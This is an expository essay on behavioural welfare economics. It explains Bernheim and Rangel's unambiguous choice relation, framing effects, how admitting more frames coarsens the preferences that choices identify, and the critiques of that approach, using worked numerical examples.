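# Which framings count for welfare, and how admitting more of them shrinks the preferences that choices identify

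## Choices, frames and the welfare-relevant domain

Behavioural welfare economics asks what is better for people whose choices are inconsistent. Economists usually count one thing as better for a person than another if she would choose it. This method works only if she would make the same choice each time, and people often would not. Douglas Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, gives an example in a 2016 article, drawing on work by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen on appetite. A man has to order either a sandwich or a salad for a lunch meeting a week away. He orders the salad if asked at one o'clock, when he has just eaten, and the sandwich if asked at four, when he is hungry. The options and the time at which he will eat are the same in both cases. Someone ordering for him who wanted to give him what he would choose for himself would not know which to order.

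### Revealed preference and choice reversals

If a man always ordered the same lunch, economists could use the theory of revealed preference to judge which lunch was better for him. The theory replaces a question about value (would he be better off with the salad?) with a question of fact (would he choose it over the sandwich?), and economists know how to collect facts about choice. Bernheim explains that this assumes that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, that coherent and stable preferences govern our judgements, and that we choose so as to benefit ourselves.

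A menu, X, is the set of options open to a person, and C(X) is the set of options she is willing to choose from it. C(X) has more than one member when she would be content with any of several options. An option x is strictly revealed preferred to y if she chooses x, and not y, from the menu {x, y}. To extend this from pairs to larger menus, economists add a consistency condition called the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this axiom, if she chooses x from some menu that includes y, then she chooses y from any menu containing both only if she is also willing to choose x. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that, given the axiom, x is strictly revealed preferred to y exactly when she never chooses y from a menu that contains x.

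The man's lunch orders do not fit a single strict ranking. At four o'clock he chooses the sandwich over the salad, so the sandwich is strictly revealed preferred to the salad. At one o'clock he does the opposite, so the salad is strictly revealed preferred to the sandwich. The notation is part of the problem, since C({sandwich, salad}) does not record when he ordered. Bernheim calls this pattern a choice reversal, in which a person chooses x in one decision problem although y is available, and chooses y in another although x is available.

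How serious a reversal is depends on why choices matter for welfare. One tradition holds that they matter because they reveal a person's true objectives, so when choices reverse, the economist looks for the objectives behind them. In *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel (2007) instead base welfare analysis on choice itself. The planner's job is to give a person what she would choose for herself, which leaves open whether she has anything like a true preference. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein, who independently developed a nearly identical notation, disagree. They hold that choice and well-being are separate in principle and that equating them is a strong assumption. Their paper *(A, f)* (2008) uses the notation mainly to describe behaviour.

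### Frames and choice situations

A frame, f, is a feature of the choice environment that can change what a person chooses but that the analyst does not treat as part of the thing chosen. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call it an "ancillary condition". Their examples include the moment of choice, the way a form presents the alternatives, the label "status quo" on one of them, and an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Salant and Rubinstein add the order of names on a ballot and the option that an online retailer has ticked in advance. A menu X together with a frame f is a choice situation, (X, f), and C(X, f) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in it. The man's two lunch orders no longer contradict each other, because they are choices from one menu in two frames.

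Bernheim and Rangel define a welfare-relevant domain, G, as the set of choice situations that the analyst uses as a guide to the person's welfare. G may include every situation that a theory of behaviour covers, or exclude some if the analyst has grounds to. In this part of the theory they take G as given, so they can ask what follows from a domain before considering which domain is right.

### The unambiguous choice relation

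Their proposal for a domain with conflicting choices in it is to keep the "never" from the standard definition and apply it across frames as well as menus. Option x stands above y if the person never chooses y, in any situation in the domain, when x is available. In symbols:

x P* y if and only if, for every (X, f) in G with x and y both in X, y is not in C(X, f).

This is the unambiguous choice relation, P*. In the lunch case, with both hours in the domain, P* leaves sandwich and salad unranked because the person's choice between them changes with the hour. She need not be indifferent between them. P* can still be informative in other cases. Bernheim describes someone whose price for an object moves between $3 and $5 as the frame changes. An analyst who follows P* concludes only that the object is worth at least $3 and no more than $5 to its owner.

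One of Salant and Rubinstein's models of behaviour illustrates P*. A shopper attaches a value to each option, and the seller's default gets a bonus. She keeps the default if its value plus the bonus is at least as great as the value of every alternative, and otherwise takes the most valuable option. Suppose x, y and z have values 1, 2 and 3, and the bonus is 1.5. When choosing between x and y, she keeps x if it is the default, because 2.5 is greater than 2, and keeps y if y is the default, so P* does not rank the pair. It does not rank y and z either, since y scores 3.5 against 3 when it is the default. But she chooses z over x even when x is the default, because x then scores only 2.5 against 3. The only ranking is therefore z P* x. Anyone who knew the shopper's values would rank all three options, but her choices across the defaults do not by themselves establish that the values count for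 welfare and the bonus is a distortion.

Some people, called consistent choosers, make the same choice in every frame studied. If a consistent chooser's choices also satisfy the standard axioms, P* is just her ordinary revealed preference. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with these people and ask what an economist can recover about their preferences and what more the economist would need to recover everyone else's.

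Bernheim and Rangel also define a weak relation, R', to express "no worse than". The relation x R' y holds if, whenever both are available, the person is willing to choose y only where she is also willing to choose x. The strict ranking derived from R' (x R' y but not y R' x) can differ from P*. Suppose she is willing to choose either x or y in one frame, but only x in another. Then R' ranks x strictly above y, but P* does not rank them, because she is sometimes willing to choose y when x is available. The two strict rankings are the same when she chooses exactly one option in each situation. She then never chooses both x and y, so x R' y holds only if she never chooses y when x is available, which is the definition of P*. The examples that follow all have single choices, so P* is enough for them.

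### Why P* has no cycles

A relation used to guide welfare judgements should not contain cycles. If a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, then whichever of the three a planner picked, another would be better. She would also be vulnerable to a money pump, in which she pays a little for each of a series of trades that look like improvements and ends up with her original option and less money.

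Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* cannot cycle, whatever the person's choices look like, if every finite menu appears in the domain in at least one frame and the person chooses something in every situation. Suppose there were a cycle, with x₁ above x₂, x₂ above x₃, and so on down to a last option that is above x₁. By the first assumption, the menu of all these options appears in the domain. The person cannot choose any option on it, because another option on the menu is above it. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. The theorem also rules out a cycle of "no worse than" steps if at least one step is strict.

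P* can lack another property that people expect of a ranking, though. Bernheim and Rangel's example has three options, no frames at all, and these choices:

| Menu | The person chooses | She passes over |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | b |
| {b, c} | b | c |
| {a, c} | c | a |
| {a, b, c} | a | b and c |

She takes b from neither of the two menus that contain both a and b, so a P* b. She also takes c from neither of the two menus that contain both b and c, so b P* c. But she takes c from the pair of a and c, and a from the full menu, so P* does not rank a and c against each other. P* is therefore not transitive. It has no cycles, however, and a is the only option on the full menu with nothing ranked above it.

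Without the last row, only the three pairs remain. She never takes a when c is available, so c P* a, and P* forms a cycle. Every option on the menu {a, b, c} then has another above it, and an analyst who had seen only the pairs could not recommend any of them. The analyst can resolve this by finding out what she would take from all three, either by watching her or by using a reliable model of her behaviour. Any choice would break the cycle. If she took b, the link from a to b would break, and if she took c, the link from b to c would.

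The result depends on an assumption about menus, which requires of frames only that each menu have at least one. An analyst can therefore exclude a great many frames without endangering the result. It may fail if she excludes menus, for instance by trusting only choices from pairs because she believes people think most clearly when they compare two things at a time. Salant and Rubinstein use a relation of this sort, which ranks x above y if the person chooses x from {x, y} in every frame. It is finer than P*, meaning that it can rank more pairs and never reverses a ranking that P* makes, but they have to impose a further condition on how choices from different menus are related to rule out cycles. Nobody observes a person choosing from every finite menu. The guarantee applies to a full description of her behaviour, part of which has to come from a model, and a modest set of real observations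 could still contain a cycle like the one above.

Call an option unimprovable in a menu if no other option in that menu beats it under P*. Anything the person chooses in the domain is unimprovable in the menu she chose it from, because P* could put another option above it only if she never chose it when that option was available. The converse fails. In the example, she only ever takes c from the menu {a, c}, yet a is also unimprovable there because she chose it from the full menu. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with a case loosely modelled on a well-known experiment with jam. Someone picks strawberry whenever there is just one other flavour on offer, and leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Her choices alone are compatible with two judgements about what is best for her when there are thirty. It might be leaving with nothing, since that is what she does, or it might be strawberry, since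 she picks it over each of the alternatives when the decision is easier.

### Attributes and frames

All of this requires deciding which features describe an option and which belong to the frame, and the notation leaves that open. An economist could remove the conflict in the lunch reversal by treating "a sandwich ordered at four" and "a sandwich ordered at one" as different options, so that the man was never choosing between the same two things. The problem is that any reversal can be removed this way. Bernheim and Rangel observe that if every feature of a decision problem counted as an attribute of the options, each option would be available in exactly one decision problem. No choice would then bear on any other, and a planner would have no relevant choices to use as a guide, because the planner's own decision is another problem with its own features.

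The analyst therefore has to separate features of the options from features of the frame, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest doing so by imagining that someone else makes the decision. Features that concern only what the person will experience stay the same when the chooser changes, so they belong to the options. If a planner must give someone a red car or a green one, she can sensibly ask which he would pick, because red means the same whoever does the picking. Other features concern, at least in part, the act of choosing, and they change with the chooser. "A sandwich that he orders at four" becomes "a sandwich that the planner orders at four", which is a new object that he has never chosen or refused. To learn from his choices, the planner has to leave such features out of the options and put them in the frame. Bernheim applies this test to hunger and concludes that hunger when a person chooses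 belongs to the frame, while hunger when he eats belongs to the description of the meal.

The test is a practical one, and it can assign to the frame things that people care about. Bernheim gives the example of a person who must decide whether to share a sum of money equally with a partner or keep all of it. He shares it because he would feel guilty otherwise, but he might be happier if somebody else imposed the selfish division, since he would then have the money without the guilt. He cares whether he is the one who decides, but the test excludes this from the options because it is a condition of choice. A planner who copied his choice would split the money equally, even though he might have been better off if she had imposed the selfish division. In his 2016 article, Bernheim assumes that the consumer cares about the conditions of choosing only insofar as they affect what he chooses, and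 treats this as the "least problematic" way to get a usable framework.

Salant and Rubinstein instead define a frame as observable information that affects choice but is irrelevant to the rational assessment of the alternatives. They give the example of a matchmaker who must choose a man from a set A for a particular woman, f. The pair (A, f) has the form of a choice situation, and the matchmaker's choice will vary with f, but the woman is not a frame, because a different woman makes for a different match. The delegation test gives the same result, since she stays the same woman if another matchmaker takes over. The two criteria may well give different results in the guilt case, because a perfectly rational person could think it relevant that he was the one who took the money. Salant and Rubinstein's definition can accommodate that, but only if the analyst already has a view about what is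 rationally relevant, and a record of choices does not contain one.

For much of what psychologists have found, the distinction between an option and its frame hardly matters. Nobody wants to say that a mug is a different mug because someone read out a random number before naming a price for it. Where analysts do disagree about what belongs to the frame, Bernheim and Rangel answer that P* is well defined wherever the line is drawn, so two people who reach different conclusions can at least trace their disagreement to where each drew the line.

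Bernheim and Rangel discuss timing in the most detail. A person chooses x over y on the day, but y over x the day before. Under the delegation test, the time of choice is part of the frame, so the two choices conflict. Some would discard the choice made on the day as a lapse of self-control. Others would discard the earlier one, arguing that people think about a reward too abstractly to appreciate it properly until it is in front of them. Discarding either choice would shrink the domain and yield a ranking, but Bernheim and Rangel hold that the pattern of choices is not enough to determine which one to discard. If both choices stay in, P* does not rank x and y.

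## How adding frames removes comparisons

When an economist keeps two conflicting choices in the domain, P* no longer ranks the two options, and adding more choices cannot restore the ranking. Let G be a welfare-relevant domain, and let H be a larger domain that contains every choice situation in G. If x P* y on H, the person never chooses y in any situation in H where x is available. Since H includes every situation in G, the same is true in G, so x P* y on G. Enlarging the domain can therefore remove rankings, but it cannot add or reverse any. This argument requires G to contain at least one situation with both x and y on the menu, which the earlier assumption about finite menus guarantees.

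The unimprovable options can only become more numerous, since an option loses that status only if P* puts something above it.

If an economist asks a person which of her two choices she stands by, Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is another choice, made in its own frame, so including it enlarges the domain again. The economist can recover the lost comparison only by also discarding the choice the person has disowned, which requires a reason for giving one of her choices authority over another.

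Replacing P* with another relation would not help unless the new relation contradicted some of the choices in the domain. Suppose a relation Q ranks x above y and P* does not. Then in some situation in the domain the person chooses y although x is available, and Q implies that she could have done better. Bernheim and Rangel use this argument to prove that P* is the finest relation under which no choice in the domain is improvable.

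### Two relations that can gain pairs

P* ranks a pair only if a condition holds in every situation in the domain, so it can lose pairs as situations are added. The same is true of the weak relation R'. Bernheim and Rangel note two related relations that do not lose pairs in this way.

One exception is the strict ranking derived from R', which can gain comparisons when frames are added. Suppose the domain has a single frame, in which someone is willing to choose either green or black tea, so neither ranks strictly above the other. If we add a frame in which she is willing to choose only green tea, then green tea ranks strictly above black, although P* does not rank the teas before or after the frame is added. The exception disappears if she chooses exactly one option in each situation, because the strict ranking derived from R' is then the same as P*.

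The other is R*, which holds between x and y unless P* ranks y above x. So x R* y means that she is willing to choose x in at least one situation where y is available. One such situation is enough, and adding others cannot undo it, so R* gains pairs as P* loses them. R* is also complete, meaning that it relates any two options in at least one direction. But the added pairs don't help a planner. When P* stops ranking x above y, R* gains y R* x and keeps x R* y, which leaves the planner with no reason to prefer either option.

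### Unanimity across frames

The proof makes no assumption about how sensibly the person chooses within a frame, but the loss of comparisons is easier to follow if each frame on its own gives a full ranking of the options. Suppose that in frame f she always chooses the available option with the highest value of u_f, and that every menu can appear in every frame. Then x P* y holds exactly when u_f(x) > u_f(y) in every frame.

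If x has the higher value in every frame, she never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, suppose x P* y. Then she does not choose y from the menu {x, y} in any frame, so she chooses x in all of them, and x has the higher value in each. Bernheim and Rangel observe that P* is then the Pareto criterion applied to one person, with each frame treated as a separate self. Because every frame's ranking is transitive, P* is also transitive in this case, unlike in the three-option example with no frames.

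Someone is thinking of renting one of four flats, a to d, and the frame is the way the letting agent presents them. The table adds one presentation at a time.

| Frames so far | Newest ranking, best first | Rankings lost | Pairs still ranked | Unimprovable among all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | none | 6 | a |
| 2 | b, a, c, d | a over b | 5 | a, b |
| 3 | a, c, b, d | b over c | 4 | a, b |
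| 4 | d, a, b, c | a, b and c over d | 1 | a, b, d |
| 5 | c, d, b, a | a over c | 0 | a, b, c, d |

The third frame removes the comparison between b and c, but it doesn't add to the unimprovable flats, because a still ranks above c. The lost comparison would matter if somebody else rented a, because a planner choosing between b and c would then have no ranking to use. The fourth frame differs from the first only in moving d from last place to first, but this removes the three comparisons that involve d.

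The order in which the frames are added changes the steps but not the final result. If the ranking c, d, b, a had come second, it would have removed five of the six pairs immediately, leaving only c over d until the ranking d, a, b, c removed that too. The number of pairs lost depends on how much the frames disagree, and two frames can remove nearly as many as five.

### Two sets of candidate rankings

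P* is a list of pairs. Some economists assume that the person has a true full ranking and want to know which rankings it could be. The candidates form an identified set, which depends on the economist's assumptions.

She might assume that one of the admitted frames reveals the true ranking, without knowing which. The identified set is then the list of rankings in the table, and has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 members as frames are added. She might instead assume only that the true ranking agrees with P* wherever P* ranks a pair. The identified set then contains every full ranking compatible with P*, and has 1, 2, 3, 12 and 24 members.

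The two sets are identical up to the third frame. After the fourth, P* ranks only one pair, a over c. Half of the 24 possible orders of four flats put a above c, so 12 candidates remain under the weaker assumption, compared with 4 under the stronger one. After the fifth frame, all 24 orders remain under the weaker assumption.

The choice between these assumptions makes no difference to a question about a single pair. All 4 candidates left after the fourth frame rank a above c, and a and c are the only pair that all of them rank the same way. The same is true of the 12. But suppose the economist learns from another source that d is better than a. Under the stronger assumption, the ranking must then be d, a, b, c, the only one of the 4 with d above a. Under the weaker one, four candidates remain, because b could still go anywhere in the order d, a, c.

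But both assumptions can be wrong. Rubinstein and Salant (2009), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, remark that P* is typically coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow. They propose starting with a hypothesis about how frames distort a true ranking. A ranking then remains a candidate for the true one only if the hypothesized distortion could have turned it into every observed ranking. More observations can only rule candidates out, so this identified set shrinks as frames are added, while the other two grow.

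In one of their examples, a person ranks three political parties as Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and as Centre, Right, Left on another. P* includes only Centre over Right. But suppose she can mistakenly swap two parties only if they are next to each other in her true ranking. Her true favourite must then come above her true least favourite on both occasions. Only Centre and Right meet this condition, so her true ranking is Centre, Left, Right. She didn't give that ranking on either occasion, so an economist who assumed that one of the two frames was right would have excluded it.

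Another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples counts more heavily against P*. Someone ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, with b above a both times. They suppose that anyone who makes a large error, reversing two options that are far apart, also reverses everything between them. The true ranking must then be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c. Swapping a and b turns each of these into one of the observed rankings, and reversing the whole order turns it into the other. Both possible true rankings put a above b, so under this assumption the only comparison on which the observed rankings agree is mistaken.

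They chose that hypothesis to make a point, and nobody has to accept it. But it shows that agreement across frames is evidence about a true ranking only if the frames do not share a distortion. This objection does not apply to Bernheim and Rangel's own use of P*, since they do not claim that it recovers a true ranking.

### How fast the pairs disappear

Suppose the ranking under each frame were drawn at random, independently of the others, with every order equally likely. Each later ranking would match the first on a given pair half the time, so the pair would stay ranked across k frames with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1/2 for two frames, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Ten options make 45 pairs. On average, five random frames would leave 2.8 of them ranked, and seven would leave fewer than one.

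Two frames remove every comparison if they give opposite rankings, such as a, b, c, d and d, c, b, a. The loss is slowest when each new frame removes only one comparison. Four options form six pairs, so at most six frames after the first can remove any. This limit is reached when each new frame swaps one more pair of neighbours in the previous ranking, turning a, b, c, d into d, c, b, a in six steps.

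Real frames are not random, because the same person with the same tastes is choosing in all of them. A frame usually changes a choice that was already close, and hardly any presentation would lead someone to take $5 over $500. Bernheim and Rangel describe people who overlook small differences between options but choose consistently when the differences are large. They also describe people whose choices between lotteries depend on framing, but who always notice when one lottery offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given prize level, and a better chance for some levels. P* keeps these comparisons however many frames the economist admits.

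The way people find frames creates a bias in the other direction. Psychologists study particular frames, and advertisers pay for them, because those frames change what people choose. A domain assembled from their work will probably contain more conflict than the situations a person meets in an ordinary week, though the amount in either case would have to be measured. Bernheim and Rangel concede that in a domain of all conceivable choice situations, inconsistency might leave choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". In that case, they consider it essential to use a smaller domain, for instance by leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser.

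Even one theory of behaviour can supply enough frames to remove comparisons that look obvious. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a model of impatience in which a person counts pleasure today in full and multiplies pleasure on any later day by a fraction, say 0.95. (The model also has an ordinary daily discount factor, which does not affect the example.) Her frame is the sequence of steps by which she decides, including any chance to commit in advance.

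Suppose that the day after tomorrow she could receive either x, which would be worth 1.04 to her then, or y, which would be worth 1. Today she can commit to y, or she can wait and choose tomorrow between x and an immediate treat worth 0.99. If she waits, she will take the treat, because tomorrow x will count for only 0.95 × 1.04, or 0.988. She foresees this, and today the treat counts for 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, while y counts for 0.95. She therefore commits to y, even though x is available and is a larger reward on the same day. If the domain includes every sequence of steps, P* does not rank x above y.

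In this example, a treat could have this effect unless x were worth more than 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Each extra day of delay allows another temptation and multiplies the threshold by the same factor. For rewards thirty days away, P* ranks x above y only if x is worth about 4.4 times as much. Bernheim and Rangel, who derive the general condition, accept that P* may be informative here about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement. P* ranks many more pairs of options if the economist keeps only situations in which the person commits to a whole plan at once. Then, if she has an ordinary budget and can save and borrow at a fixed interest rate, the only unimprovable plan is the one she would choose on the first day.

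### Ranges of value

When one of the options is money, the lost comparisons appear as a wider range of prices. For the person whose price for an object moves between $3 and $5, a new frame in which her price is $4 changes nothing, but one in which it is $6 stretches the range to between $3 and $6. No additional frame can narrow the range. Only the lowest and highest prices determine it, so a single outlier can widen it a great deal.

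Bernheim extends this to policies. Suppose that in frame f a consumer behaves as if she were maximising y + U(x, f), where y is money and x stands for everything else she consumes. A policy moves her from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁). In frame f, the change is worth

y₁ − y₀ + U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f).

The lowest value across frames is c_B and the highest is c_A. The policy is worth having if it costs less than c_B and not worth having if it costs more than c_A. For costs in between, P* doesn't determine whether it is worth having. Adding frames can widen this range but never narrow it, and the reverse is true of excluding them.

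The same reasoning works when the frame acts through an anchor, a number that someone mentions before the person chooses. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec gave the name "coherent arbitrariness" to behaviour in which the anchor shifts people's valuations but their choices are consistent for any given anchor. Bernheim and Rangel model it with the function

U(y, z | d) = u(y) + d v(z),

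where y and z are quantities of two goods and d is the effect of the anchor, which lies somewhere between d_L and d_H. The difference in value between two bundles is the difference in u plus d times the difference in v. Plotted against d, this is a straight line, and a straight line that is above zero at both ends is above zero everywhere between them. P* therefore ranks one bundle over another exactly when it has the higher value at both d_L and d_H. Anchors between the two extremes remove nothing.

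Suppose y is money, u(y) = y, v(z) = 2√z, and z costs $1 a unit. The person then buys d² units, as long as she can afford them. If d ranges from 1.5 to 2.5, she buys between 2.25 and 6.25 units, and every purchase in that range is unimprovable. This remains true if the domain contains only the two extreme anchors, even though she would then choose only 2.25 or 6.25 units. Starting from 4 units, for example, buying more would look worse to her at the low anchor, and buying less would look worse at the high one.

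If the price rises to $2 while the anchor in force stays at 2, she cuts her purchases from 4 units to 1. Bernheim and Rangel's formula compensates her for the extra $1 she pays for the unit she still buys, and for what the other three units were worth to her beyond their old price, which is 2d − 3 dollars at anchor d. The total is 2d − 2 dollars. This equals $2, the standard answer, at the anchor in force, but it ranges from $1 to $3 across all the admitted anchors. If the anchors ranged only from 1.9 to 2.1, the total would range from $1.80 to $2.20.

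When only the anchor changes and the options stay the same, the resulting range always includes zero. Under P*, then, a change of frame alone is never clearly a gain or a loss.

### When the anomalies are small

The range in the price example narrows towards the standard answer as the anchors come together, and a similar result holds quite generally. Suppose a standard utility function u describes the person's behaviour approximately, so that in every situation in the domain her choice falls short of the best available option by at most e. Then P* ranks x above y whenever u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than e, because choosing y when x is available would fall short of the best option by more than e. For the shopper with a bonus of 1.5 for the default, for example, P* ranks only the two options whose values differ by more than 1.5.

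This argument depends on the size of the errors that frames cause, not on the number of frames. A single frame that causes a large error can remove important comparisons, even though a thousand frames that each cause small errors can remove only close ones.

Bernheim and Rangel prove a version of this as a limit. They consider a sequence of patterns of behaviour in which the person's choices approach, across all menus and frames at once, the choices that maximise u. For any option x and any positive margin, P* eventually ranks x as u does against every option that is better or worse by at least that margin. The unimprovable options approach those that maximise u, and the upper and lower bounds on compensation both approach the standard figure. Many economists already believed that standard welfare analysis is roughly right when anomalies are small. Bernheim and Rangel argue that this belief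 had lacked a formal justification, because there was no welfare criterion for anomalous behaviour to compare with the standard one.

Their condition is more demanding than it may appear, because it measures closeness by how similar the chosen option is to the best one. Two very different holidays can be almost equally good. If a frame leads someone to choose the slightly worse one, her choice is far from the best option by this measure, even though she loses very little. The anchoring model fails the condition because, however close two anchors are, some pair of very different bundles is so nearly tied that changing the anchor reverses the choice. The simpler argument about the size of the loss covers such cases and leads to the same conclusion.

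Small anomalies can matter more when a planner deals with many people. An allocation of goods is Pareto optimal if no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, applies this test with a unanimity relation for each person. Suppose Ann would exchange a unit of some good for anything from $1.50 to $2.50, depending on the frame, and Ben for anything from $1.80 to $2.20. No price would let both gain from a trade in every frame, so the allocation is optimal. Moving a little of the good from Ann to Ben shifts these ranges slightly, but they still overlap, so the new allocation is optimal too. If Ann's only price were $2.00 and Ben's were $2.05, a small trade would benefit both.

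In the standard theory with two people and two goods, the optimal allocations form a curve. With ranges of this kind they form a region, which Mandler shows can have as many dimensions as the set of all allocations. In the anchoring model, this requires at least as many frames as goods. A planner who starts inside the region has no reason to respond to a small distortion, such as minor pollution from one person's consumption that affects another, because the allocation typically remains optimal.

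Bernheim and Rangel reply that this does not trouble them, because the region is almost as thin as the curve when the anomalies are small. A planner could still detect large distortions with a thin region, but their theorem does not establish how small the anomalies must be for the region to be thin. In the published version of his paper, Mandler (2014) reports that slight disagreement between frames can make every allocation Pareto optimal.

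## The case for admitting every frame not shown to mislead

An economist who finds P* too coarse can always make it finer by leaving out some of the conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel accept this in some cases, but they want her to state which choices she left out and, where possible, to justify the exclusion by objective criteria. Until someone gives such a justification, the conflicting choices stay in the domain, and the economist reports that it is ambiguous which option is better for the person.

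### Why choices count

Their position starts from the claim that choices are a guide to welfare "because they are choices", whether or not they reveal anything else about the person. In his 2008 lecture, Bernheim draws on the economist Ian Little for two kinds of argument that might support this claim.

One kind of argument appeals to well-being. Choice may be an imperfect sign of what makes a person's life go well, but perhaps no better sign is available. If a person takes A over B every time, and nobody can get her to take B without misleading, confusing or coercing her, it seems safe to presume that she is better off with A. John Stuart Mill also made the liberal argument that people do better in a society that respects their choices than in one that lets officials second-guess them.

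The other kind treats self-determination as a right, as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick did. He concluded that the state should do little more than protect people from coercion. Bernheim argues that a government that does more should still judge its effects on people by what they would have chosen for themselves.

These arguments are most persuasive when a person's choices agree. If she chooses A in one frame and B in another, both choices are hers, and an economist who discards one needs a reason beyond respect for choice. The two kinds of argument differ in what could count as a reason. Someone who respects choice only because it tends to promote well-being should be willing to discard a frame after learning that people fare badly when they choose in it. Someone who regards self-determination as a right would want to know whether the person was really deciding for herself.

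### The finest relation that never overrules a choice

Say that a relation Q never overrules a choice if whatever the person chooses in the domain is unimprovable under Q in the menu she chose it from. A relation that ranks nothing at all passes this test, but P* is the finest that does, as the earlier proof established. In symbols, Bernheim and Rangel's theorem is:

if Q never overrules a choice in G, then x Q y implies x P* y.

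For the shopper who gives the default a bonus, P* ranks only z above x. An economist might want to add that z is better than y, because the shopper values z more. But the economist would then have to say that the shopper makes a mistake when she keeps y as the default. That may be right, but the economist would need a reason for thinking so.

One might also ask for the reverse, a relation under which the only unimprovable options in a menu are ones the person chooses from it. Often no such relation exists. In the earlier example with three options, she takes c from {a, c}, so the relation would have to rank c above a. But she only ever takes a from {a, b, c}, where c would then improve on it.

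In his 2016 article, Bernheim derives P* differently. He asks for a relation without cycles that ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and under which no choice in the domain is improvable. Only P* meets these requirements. The economist must include every pair in P* to respect unanimous choices, and she cannot add any other pair without overruling a choice.

The ban is the requirement an opponent is most likely to reject. Bernheim defends it by pointing out that the economist has already had the chance to remove mistaken choices from the domain, using any evidence she likes. If she still thinks one of the remaining choices is a mistake, she should have removed it earlier.

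This defence assumes that removing mistaken choices one at a time will leave some sound ones. Rubinstein and Salant's examples, in which every observed ranking is distorted, suggest that sometimes none may be left. Bernheim thinks that such cases usually come from imagining too few settings. People tend to favour the first names on a list, for instance, but they may not do so when there are only two names, or when the options appear on a screen in positions that give neither an advantage. He also doubts theories that leave no undistorted setting. An economist might claim that a man who never orders salad really prefers it and avoids it only out of habit. If the man would not order salad in any circumstances, Bernheim does not accept that he would be better off with it by his own judgement.

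### What follows if every frame is admitted

P* never ranks another option on the menu above the one a person chose, as long as that choice is in the domain. So if the domain contains every choice situation, nobody can claim to improve on any of her choices by giving her something else from the same menu.

Suppose an employee contributes nothing to her pension when the default is 0 per cent and 3 per cent when the default is 3 per cent, although both options are available in each case. P* does not rank the two options, because she chooses each when the other is available. It therefore cannot show that an employer who raises the default has made her better or worse off. A ban, however, could leave her with an option that she never chooses when the banned one is available. P* could then show that the ban had harmed her, but it could never show that she had gained from losing the option she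 chose.

Bernheim and Rangel extend this to whole markets. The standard first welfare theorem establishes that competitive markets are Pareto efficient if consumers are rational and certain other conditions hold. Their version requires almost nothing of consumers. Suppose P* ranked some feasible allocation above the market outcome for everybody. If anyone could have afforded her share of that allocation, it would have been on her menu, and she could not have chosen what she did. So nobody could have afforded her share, and the allocation would cost more at market prices than the market outcome. Some firm could then have earned more by helping to produce it. But the theorem assumes that firms already maximise their profits, so no such allocation exists.

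This theorem allows consumers' choices to depend heavily on anchors, defaults and the order of items on a shelf. The result is therefore very general, but it is less reassuring than the standard one, because "efficient" now means only that no alternative is better for everyone by a test that counts every frame. The theorem does not cover ordinary market failures such as pollution. It may also fail if the economist excludes some choices, since people could be making those choices in the market.

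Bernheim and Rangel do not insist on admitting every choice. They would exclude one made by someone who misunderstood what was on offer (Bernheim later called this a characterisation failure). Advocates of "nudges", such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, favour changing defaults and similar features to steer people towards better decisions. Bernheim and Rangel observe that claims that nudges have improved people's choices depend on assumptions, often unstated, about which choices count. They are sympathetic to making such assumptions, but want those who make them to state and defend them.

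### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

Conflicts are hardest to settle when the person seems to understand her options fully. Suppose she values an enjoyment today in full and any later enjoyment at half, with no other discounting. She can have a reward worth 10 today or one worth 15 tomorrow. If she chooses today, the later reward counts for only 0.5 × 15, or 7.5, so she takes the 10. If she had chosen yesterday, both rewards would have been in the future and would have counted for 5 and 7.5, so she would have taken the 15.

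When both dates are in the domain, P* does not rank the two rewards. The table shows how large the later reward would have to be for P* to rank it above or below the reward of 10.

| Choices in the domain | Later reward ranks higher if worth | Sooner reward ranks higher if the later one is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Made the day before | more than 10 | less than 10 |
| Made on the day | more than 20 | less than 20 |
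| Both | more than 20 | less than 10 |

Many economists trust the earlier choice because she makes it well in advance, while the later one looks like a lapse of self-control. She may well regret having taken the 10. These economists evaluate people's lives by what those people would choose well in advance, a standard they call the long-run criterion.

The opposing argument, that people overthink a reward until it is in front of them, has support outside economics. Bernheim remarks that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds tend to regret having worked too much. He wonders whether economists who favour the long-run criterion are successful workaholics who think everybody else should be more like them. He accepts that addiction is a problem, because there is evidence that addictive substances cause a particular brain system to malfunction, but he does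 not think this evidence justifies distrusting every impatient choice.

Her choices cannot settle the matter, because several theories predict exactly the same choices and disagree about her welfare. Bernheim lists five in his lecture, three of which are easy to apply to this example:

- She really values every day equally, so the 15 is better for her. On the day, an irrational attraction to the immediate reward makes her take the 10.
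- An enjoyment really loses half its value with each day of delay, so the 10 is better for her. When she chooses a day ahead, anxiety about the more distant future makes her give the later reward too much weight.
- She has two selves with equal bargaining power, a planner who values every day equally and a doer who cares only about the present. On the day, the doer's interest in the 10 outweighs the planner's interest in the 15. A day earlier the doer has nothing at stake, and the planner gets the 15.

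An experimenter could offer her thousands of choices between rewards at different dates without finding one for which these theories predict different choices. If the model predicts her choices well, that supports all three equally. Bernheim concludes that "[n]either position is obviously superior" and would keep both dates in the domain.

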